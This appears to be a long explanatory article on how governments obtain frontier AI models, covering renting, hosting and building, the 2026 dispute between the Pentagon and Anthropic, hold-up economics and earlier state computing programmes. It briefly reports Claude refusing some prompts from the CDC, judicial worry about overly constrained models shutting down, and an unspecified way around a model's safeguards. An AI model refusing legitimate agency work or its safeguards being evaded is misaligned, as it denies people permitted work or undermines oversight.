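# Government-built frontier AI labs, and the role of public stakes in chip firms and venture funds

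## What counts as a government having its own frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capability is at or near the best available at the time. It can write, program, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Private companies train the leading models, and most governments use them under contract, as other customers do. Some governments want more than a contract, and their most direct option is a state-run lab, which trains models under government ownership or direct control. They can also work through research laboratories they already own, buy shares in companies that make AI chips, put public money into venture funds, take stakes in AI companies, or use the law to direct a private lab.

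These courses lead to quite different results, because "having" a model can mean anything from holding a login to being able to build the model's successor. RAND, a US research institute, applies the word "frontier" to models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time of their development, so a government that meets this standard one year will fall short the next unless somebody trains a newer model.

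### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Software sets the weights during training by running examples through the network, measuring the errors in its output and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. The finished weights are a set of computer files. Anyone who has these files and suitable chips can run, copy or alter the model, which is why much of the argument about state control is about who holds the weights.

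According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed this data through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, until the network's weights capture broad patterns of language and fact. Pre-training uses a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the time spent running them. It produces a base model, which has wide knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

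Developers do that fitting in post-training. They train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on people's judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks that the answers are right. Developers alternate between these methods and testing until the model meets their specifications. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but much more skilled labour for its size.

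Then somebody has to run the model for users, a step that engineers call inference. The developer also adds other software around the model, such as an interface, filters that block harmful requests, and tools for searching the web or operating other programs. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. Inference needs compute as well, and recent models need more of it than earlier ones because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. According to the report, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra compute during inference, and less from larger pre-training runs. A government can therefore gain more than before by working on a base model that someone else trained, but running the model well costs more.

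One organisation may pre-train a model, another may adapt it and a third may run it. A government can therefore join at almost any stage, and the more stages it takes on, the less it depends on others.

### Buying, adapting and building

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options for getting a large language model (LLM), the type behind ChatGPT, into buy, hybrid and build. Both the cost and the government's control increase from buy to hybrid to build. Several members of the team helped create public models in Singapore and Switzerland, so their account of what building involves comes from experience.

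At the low end, a government's software sends text to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the company charges by the amount of text it processes. This is the quickest way to start and needs almost no hardware, but data leaves the government's own network, and the company decides the price, the version of the model and whether the service continues. Australia's 12-month agreement with OpenAI for AI services is an example of buying, but governments seldom publish the details of such contracts, so outsiders can't easily tell what form the access takes.

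With a private copy, the vendor supplies a dedicated instance of a trained model, which may run in an approved cloud or on the government's own machines. Sensitive data stays inside that environment, and the version does not change without warning. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where OpenAI's o3 model runs on a government supercomputer. A private copy costs more to set up than API access, so it saves money only for heavy, steady workloads.

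A government can also license a company's base model and do the post-training itself, in a secure facility and on its own data. This avoids the expense and risk of pre-training but still lets the government shape how the model behaves. Lu and colleagues describe this route but don't name a government that has taken it. The nearest candidate is the US Defense Department. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes "government-tuned" models on the department's internal platform, but that phrase could mean that either officials or the vendors did the tuning. If the vendors did it, the department has only bought a customised product.

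Adapting an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, ranks higher on the scale than licensing a commercial model because it gives a government more control, even though the licensed model may well be stronger. A licensor keeps its rights in the base model and can limit what the licensee does with it, whereas a government that adapts downloaded weights controls the resulting model and where it runs. Singapore has done this with recent versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. However, developers of open-weight models rarely disclose all their training data, and their licences may forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for its first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use, which was one reason Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch.

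Training from scratch is the most demanding route and gives the most control, because the government or its chosen institution decides what data goes in and how the model should behave at every stage. Switzerland's Apertus, which public researchers trained on a publicly funded supercomputer, is a clear example. Neither Apertus nor SEA-LION is a frontier model, and training a model from scratch does not guarantee that it will perform well.

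Lu and colleagues' hybrid group also includes two arrangements that don't change the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages in a private database and gives them to a purchased model along with the question. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government training agency, analyses about 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. In a sovereign cloud partnership, the machines and data stay inside national borders while a company supplies the model, as in the one France and Germany announced in November 2025 with the French developer Mistral and the German software firm SAP. Both arrangements give a government firm control over its data but not much over the model.

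Lu and colleagues count a model as government-built if its maker is a ministry, or a university, state-owned enterprise or private firm over which the government has effective influence. This is reasonable for a guide to procurement, where results matter more than legal form. But it calls for some caution, because it stretches the idea of a sovereign model (one that a state funds or controls in order to depend less on foreign suppliers) to include a subsidised company's commercial product, and so covers much more than state-run labs.

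### Hosting a model, owning its weights and training the next one

The Los Alamos case shows how easily these three can be confused. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to putting one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes Vox journalist Joshua Keating, who wrote that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on Venado on a classified network.

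The United States government had a hosted copy of an OpenAI model rather than its own frontier AI. The weights sat on a government machine in a government building, cut off from OpenAI's servers, but the laboratory described the arrangement as a partnership with OpenAI and did not announce any transfer of ownership. Physical possession still has advantages. OpenAI cannot switch off a copy on a classified network from its own offices, and what the scientists type stays on that network. But the government's right to modify the model, pass it to another agency or keep using it after the agreement ends depends on the contract.

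The word "government" can be ambiguous here. Los Alamos, for example, is a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory. The government owns the site, and a private entity, Triad National Security, manages it for the Energy Department and employs the staff.

Owning a model's weights gives a government more control than hosting the model. It can retrain the model, run as many copies as its chips allow and keep them running for as long as it likes, without the supplier's consent. But a model that isn't updated soon compares poorly with the latest commercial ones. Lu and colleagues point out that the big commercial developers replace or retire their versions within months to roughly a year. Singapore can use its adapted SEA-LION weights as it likes, within the terms of the original licences. But it started several versions from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, so the quality of the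 next one depends partly on whether companies like these keep giving good models away.

Training the next model requires much more than a copy of the current one. It takes far more chips than hosting does. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, which is plenty for running o3 but far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for pre-training. Chip count is not the only factor, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 processors. Training also takes people who have done it before, prepared data, and software that keeps thousands of chips working together and recovers when some of them fail. A government can buy the hardware, but Lu and colleagues found that nobody sells ready-made training software for the largest runs, and that freely available versions lag well behind what the companies use.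 They describe the skill as cumulative and call the shortfall that a country builds up by putting off the learning "capability debt". They also warn that losing one lead engineer can set a project back by months or years.

A rough test for any announcement of "sovereign" AI is what the government would have left if its supplier vanished. A government that rents through an API would have nothing. One that hosts the model might have a working copy of uncertain legal standing, and one that owns the model would have a copy that slowly falls behind. Only a government that can train models could produce a replacement.

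### Ownership, control and access

Discussions of the financial and legal routes similarly confuse ownership, control and access. Ownership means holding shares, property or weights. Control means the power to decide what a lab trains, whom it serves and when it releases a model. Access means being able to use the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes a similar distinction, treating nationalisation, the transfer of a private company to state ownership, as the most extreme of many measures. Its more useful questions are who has custody of a system, who may release it and who has the final say.

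Events in the United States during 2026 show how far the three can diverge. A federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which labs let the government test new models before release, an arrangement described in the Cairo Review essay as "state access without formal state control". The government soon went beyond the order. In June it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic shut off the affected models completely because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Washington decided who could use these models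 without owning any part of them. Customers abroad, including foreign governments, could lose access through a decision they had no part in.

China's government likewise relies on control more than on ownership. The Cairo Review essay describes this approach as steering: Beijing shapes what private AI firms do through registration rules, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has less reason to take them over. A government can also own part of a company in the AI supply chain without controlling any model. The US government holds shares in the chipmaker Intel, for example, but they give it no right to any model's weights.

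The table sets out what each route gives a government in itself, before any extra terms that it might negotiate.

| Route | Ownership | Control | Access to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting or hosting a company's model | None | Whatever the contract grants | Yes, while the agreement lasts |
| State-run lab | The lab and its weights | Full | Only if the lab reaches the frontier |
| Public research laboratory | Site and computers; rights in models vary | Over the research programme | Through companies' models that it hosts |
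| Shares in a chip firm | Part of a hardware supplier | Depends on the shares; none over models | None |
| Government venture fund | Small holdings in start-ups, or rights to buy them | Little | Rarely; more often to start-ups' products |
| Stake in an AI company | Part of the company | Depends on votes, board seats or vetoes | None without a separate agreement |
| Legal powers over a private lab | None, short of nationalisation | Over particular decisions, such as release | Possible, where the law allows it |

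A government is fully able to train the next model only if it runs its own lab, or takes over a private lab without losing the staff. Public research laboratories have some of what is needed, mainly scientists and supercomputers.

### The position in December 2026

Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. No publicly known state-run lab matches them, though a classified programme could exist. The US military also relies on commercial models, which suggests that it has no equivalent of its own. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the military gave about three million workers access to ChatGPT and Grok. When it fell out with Anthropic, it turned to that company's competitors. The closest challengers from outside the United States are Chinese open-weight models, which are also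 built by companies. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) cited tests that put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 level with leading American models in July, though Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had tried it on programming tasks, thought it about equal to the best public models of a few months earlier.

South Korea has one of the more ambitious public plans. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier project, and *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives a start date of March 2027. The state would hold equity, possibly in a company set up for the purpose, and private developers would contribute matching funds and take part in the work. The stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

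## Why a state might want to own its models

A government that uses a company's model needs the company to agree to its uses of the model and to supply the next one. This usually causes no trouble, but in 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not agree on what the military could use Claude for. The department lost a supplier it had come to depend on. The episode gives some idea of how damaging such a loss is and how much owning a model would have helped.

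### The contract and the two refused uses

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that, with a few exceptions, neither side disputed. The military had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, from March 2025, and in July the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as the other firms chosen that month. Although the Pentagon had chosen four suppliers, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", Anthropic (GovExec,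 2026).

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with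 data about Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thought a company should not make that decision. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct some production. Lin later pointed out that using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which conflicted with designating the company a danger. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

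### The designation and the court cases

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already relied on it, like the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

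Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the department's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin in San Francisco. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains this difference. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

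Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

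Lin gave her full judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, that it had given the company no proper chance to respond, and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Much of this depended on whether Anthropic could control Claude after the military had deployed it. A memorandum by Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*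 (2026) reported.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, two to one. The majority read the 2018 law as requiring no hostile motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by CCIA). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with sabotage and deception. On the majority's reading, she thought, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable.

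Both judgments can stand because they concern different laws, and Anthropic remains shut out of the defence purchases that the 2018 law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

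The evidence about deployed models matters more to the question of ownership than who won. It supports the view that a supplier cannot suddenly switch off a copy that the customer hosts, such as OpenAI's model at Los Alamos. But hosting a copy does not remove limits that the developer trained into the model. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency that was using the commercial version. The agency needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem, which an owner of the weights might not have needed. Hosting a copy also does not guarantee access to the next model, which is what the Pentagon lost.

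### Whether the Pentagon began building its own models

In March 2026 several headlines suggested that the Pentagon would replace Claude with its own models. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was working to "develop alternatives". TechCrunch's *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says* used the same wording, and a summary of that article on the aggregator Briefly described the alternatives as "independent AI capabilities" in place of outside vendors.

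All of this came from one interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments". eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* includes his next sentence, in which he said that engineering work had begun on these models. "Government-owned" describes the environments, meaning the computers and networks, rather than the models, and engineering work need not mean training. Bloomberg's own article went on to describe efforts to install a different model. Stanley also expected the models to be ready for operational use "very soon", which fits connecting an existing model to a secure network much better than building several from scratch. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* understood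 him this way.

Michael was more explicit that month, saying in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* that the department had already deployed OpenAI's model and that Google's Gemini would be next. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven firms to bring AI onto its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. Later in May Michael put the number at eight.

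GenAI.mil followed the same pattern. It had 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The products were called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, so they were commercial models adapted for military use. OpenAI had promised ChatGPT for early July, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker 2026) mentions months of security testing.

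None of these reports describes the Pentagon training a large model itself. The March claim could still be true, but Stanley's words don't support it, and everything the department is known to have done since suggests that it is hosting models.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Vincent quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, the military's main targeting and intelligence software, had moved months earlier and that the rest would move by the end of the month. This was quick for the Pentagon, but it missed two deadlines. Trump's six months ended at the end of August, and the 180 days allowed by an internal order of 5 March ended on 1 September.

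Such a change is slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to remove each integration separately and the replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Some Pentagon employees and contractors did not want to change at all, and told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives.

It is hard to say how much better one leading model is than another. In March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could need months to come close to Claude for warfare. Michael, who had an obvious interest in playing this down, described the leading models as largely interchangeable. In September he said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both accounts may be true, because models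 can change a lot in six months. Another official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, but blamed the government platform, which offered no API access and no way to build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). A state that trained its own excellent model would have the same problem if it ran the model on such a platform.

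### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Economists use the term "hold-up" for the power a supplier gains once its customer depends on it. Oliver Williamson worked out the idea in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among several bidders. Afterwards it spends money on things that are worth much less with any other supplier, such as connecting the product to its systems, training staff and getting security approvals. Leaving becomes expensive, so the supplier can demand better terms or refuse to continue. Contracts can't fully prevent this because nobody can foresee every situation. Williamson concluded that organisations tend to make a thing themselves when buying it would tie them closely to one supplier.

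In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that the owner of an asset holds the residual right of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Owning an asset therefore protects the owner's investment in it, but the other party loses bargaining power and has less reason to put in effort. A government that owned a model's weights could settle any argument about permitted uses in its own favour. The researchers who might have improved the model would then have less to gain from doing so.

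Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this to public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). In their model, a private contractor has strong reasons to innovate and to cut costs, even when the cuts lower quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. Public employees have weaker reasons to do either, since they need official approval for changes and keep little of the gain. Public provision therefore works best where careless cost-cutting would do serious harm and innovation matters little. They thought there was a strong case for public provision of police and armed forces, and for private production of weapons. Both arguments apply to a frontier model that helps to choose targets, because its mistakes can be grave and are hard to define in a contract, but a supplier that stops innovating falls behind within months.

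The quarrel with Anthropic fits the theory only in part. The department wanted new terms, while Anthropic's two limits had been in the military usage policy all along, so Anthropic was not raising its demands once the military depended on Claude. That dependence still made Anthropic's refusal more serious than it would have been from one supplier among several. But Anthropic had also gone through an 18-month vetting process to get its security clearance and had built special models for the department, which then threatened it with exclusion or compulsion unless it gave way. Governments can hold up their suppliers too, and a company that expects this will be warier of investing in government work.

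Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a case for the Pentagon that comes closer to hold-up. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects that a vendor whose product is critical to a mission "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, the uncertainty harms commanders even if the vendor never refuses anything in a crisis. This is a fair point about planning, but it supports choosing another vendor, or owning a model, more than it supports blacklisting the first vendor.

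### When owning pays

A simple calculation brings the considerations together. Owning a model is worth the money when

p × L > C + Q

Here p is the chance that the supplier refuses to serve the government, L is the loss if it does, C is the extra cost of owning a model instead of renting one, and Q is the loss from using a weaker model. The left side is the expected loss from depending on the supplier, and the right side is what the state gives up to avoid that dependence.

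As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a government's only supplier has a 30% chance of refusing to supply it over five years, and a refusal would cost the government $50 billion. The expected loss is $15 billion. If owning a model costs an extra $6 billion and the model's weakness costs another $6 billion, the total is $12 billion, so owning is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of refusal falls below 24% (12 divided by 50).

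Adding suppliers is a cheap way to lower p. If each of three firms has a 30% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if they always refuse together, the chance stays at 30%, and the second and third suppliers add no protection.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing them all (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
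| One | 30% | $15 billion | Own |
| Two, deciding independently | 9% | $4.5 billion | Rent |
| Three, deciding independently | 2.7% | $1.35 billion | Rent |
| Three that always refuse together | 30% | $15 billion | Own |

Real firms are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a single event with a 10% chance would make all three refuse, while each firm's overall chance of refusing stays at 30%. The government then has about an 11% chance of losing all three, which is four times the figure for independent firms but still too low in this example to justify owning its models.

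American AI companies have some reasons to refuse the government together. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and that the companies might fear revolts by their engineers, like the one that led Google to leave the military's Project Maven in 2018. Employees of both companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI and Google still signed with the Pentagon. When one firm turns down a large customer, its rivals stand to gain by accepting, and in 2026 that mattered more to them than any sympathy they felt.

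Foreign governments that rent American models are more exposed than the Pentagon. Washington showed in June and July that it could decide who may use new American models, and one such order can stop several companies from serving a customer on the same day. Having three American suppliers may therefore protect Seoul or Paris little more than having one. So it can make sense for the Pentagon to rent models and for an ally to own one, even if the ally's model would be weaker.

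Some of the quantities in the formula can change. For a government that hosts its models, L starts small and grows as the hosted copy ages. The government's own conduct also affects p, because threatening suppliers gives them reason to leave.

A government can also rent the best model for daily work and keep a weaker one of its own in reserve. It then avoids most of Q, but the reserve makes up for only part of the loss when a supplier refuses. In the example, a reserve model that averted 60% of L would save an expected $9 billion with one supplier, more than the $6 billion it costs. With three independent suppliers, it would save only about $0.8 billion, well below its cost.

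### More public capacity or more suppliers

Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins make the fullest argument for doing more inside government in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). They see Anthropic as one instance of a dependence on companies that began long before AI. During the Second World War, government planners told industry what to produce, allocated scarce materials and set prices. From the late 1970s, the government handed more and more development to companies, and in doing so lost much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Competition was supposed to make this cheaper, but after the Cold War the defence industry shrank to a few dominant firms and costs did not fall.

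Their main example is the Maven Smart System, the software from which the Pentagon had to remove Claude. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Maven combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. Language models from Anthropic or OpenAI are only one kind of tool inside it. They argue that a military that rents all this has limited ability to oversee the systems behind life-and-death decisions.

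They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems that models learn from and process. They accept that this would bring inefficiency and upfront costs, and they would have the government keep buying commercial technology where that makes sense. This proposal is much more modest than a state-run frontier lab. In the formula, C is lower because the state takes on less, and Q need not arise, since the military could keep using the best commercial models on top of data systems that it controls.

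Their doubts about whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude are less well supported. The reports they cite on its struggles to remove Claude date from March, well before Michael gave his figure of 90%. Michael is in charge of the change and so not a neutral source, but OpenAI, Google and xAI were plainly supplying the military by then.

The Pentagon says it had too few suppliers. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any one model may fall behind, and he wanted several so that the department could use whichever was leading. This is also an argument against a state-built model, at least as the military's main one, because a government that has spent billions on its own model will find it hard to switch when a better one appears.

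The events of 2026 mostly support Michael's position on language models. One supplier refused to allow two uses, others took over its work, and the department got the terms it wanted within months. But his answer doesn't address Toh and Mullins's main concern, which is that Palantir will still own the Maven Smart System no matter how often the Pentagon changes the language model inside it.

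## Earlier government computing and AI programmes

Governments have paid for advanced computing since the 1940s. In most programmes, officials chose the goal, and universities and companies built the systems. The programmes differed more in who owned the result and whether anyone used it.

### The Manhattan Project and the laboratories it left behind

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was not a computing programme, but American politicians often compare AI with it, and it led to the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement at Los Alamos and other US laboratories.

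The engineer Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development from June 1941. According to *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026), he signed about 2,500 contracts with universities and companies instead of building government laboratories. The contracts were worth more than $536 million by mid-1946. Bush paid the contractors' overheads and let the scientists run their own work. The Army took over the office's atomic work in 1942.

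The Army kept using contractors but owned the sites. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Scientists had discovered fission only in December 1938 and most of the experts worked in universities, so the government had no nuclear industry to catch up with and got ahead of companies by hiring academics.

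The project cost about $2 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put this at $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. It calculated that the project accounted for 1% of federal spending, or 0.4% of GDP, in its peak year.

The government also set out to own the inventions. Picker (2014) describes two kinds of wartime research contract. One let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would hold the rights. The other let the contractor patent the invention and gave the government a free licence for military use. Officials on the bomb project wanted complete ownership. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* reports that they recorded more than 5,600 inventions and secretly filed about 2,100 patent applications, covering everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". *Patenting the bomb* describes this as an improvised attempt at legal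 control. The attempt was feasible because private firms had few earlier claims in the field, which is not true of AI.

A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in January 1947 and kept the wartime arrangement, in which the government decides what the laboratory works on and a contractor employs the staff. This lets the contractor pay more than the civil service does, and the government can replace the contractor without losing the scientists. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia this way, without a fee, from 1949 to 1993. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories.

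The Pentagon now wants something similar for AI hardware. James Mazol, its deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department could not train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol wants Congress to fund "sovereign data centers" that would be "government-owned, contractor-operated". Funding these centres would not provide the staff to train models in them.

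### SAGE and the codebreakers' computers

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to combine radar reports from across the continent and guide fighters towards incoming bombers. No company sold a computer that could do this. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was building one, Whirlwind, which could respond to events as they happened. The Navy had originally paid for it as a flight simulator. From 1951 the military funded MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory, which designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence system built around this technology.

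IBM built the computers. Each weighed about 250 tons and contained some 50,000 vacuum tubes, and most sites had two so that one could take over if the other failed. RAND took on the programming and had to train programmers, because hardly any existed. The work grew so large that in 1957 RAND split it off as a separate organisation, the System Development Corporation.

The first SAGE centre opened in 1958. When the Air Force finished the network in the early 1960s, the main Soviet threat was shifting from bombers to missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Estimates of its cost usually range from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars. The system worked, and the Air Force kept it running until the early 1980s, but its military value was doubtful.

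IBM gained more from SAGE. It learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, then the best way to store data inside a computer, and used its experience to build a reservation system for American Airlines. The government owned the machines but not all the intellectual property in them. MIT held the patent on core memory, and in 1964 IBM paid MIT $13 million for the rights.

Codebreakers were the other demanding customers of the period. Former Navy codebreakers founded Engineering Research Associates in 1946. The company delivered a computer called Atlas to the Navy in 1950 and was offering a commercial version a year later. The Army's codebreakers built their own computer, Abner, and finished it in 1952, the year the National Security Agency (NSA) took over their work.

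After that the NSA relied mainly on industry. In 1957 it began Project Lightning, a five-year, $25 million programme that paid IBM, other companies and several universities to develop much faster circuits. IBM also built Harvest, a codebreaking machine that the agency received in 1962 and used for 14 years. Harvest extended Stretch, a computer IBM had designed for Los Alamos. IBM lost money on Stretch but reused much of the technology in its commercial computers.

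Most NSA budgets from those years were secret, so outsiders cannot give a reliable total. The agency was ahead of industry mainly because it knew what it needed. Its mathematicians understood the problem well enough to specify a machine that no commercial customer would have ordered, and companies then worked out how to build it.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Strategic Computing Initiative was the largest early attempt by the US government to produce AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before the historians had finished, and never gave them full access to its files.

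Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that progress in each would support the next and lead to "machine intelligence". He did not want to promise particular products, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague. Cooper added three applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. The money came from President Reagan's defence build-up, and fear of Japanese computing helped persuade Congress.

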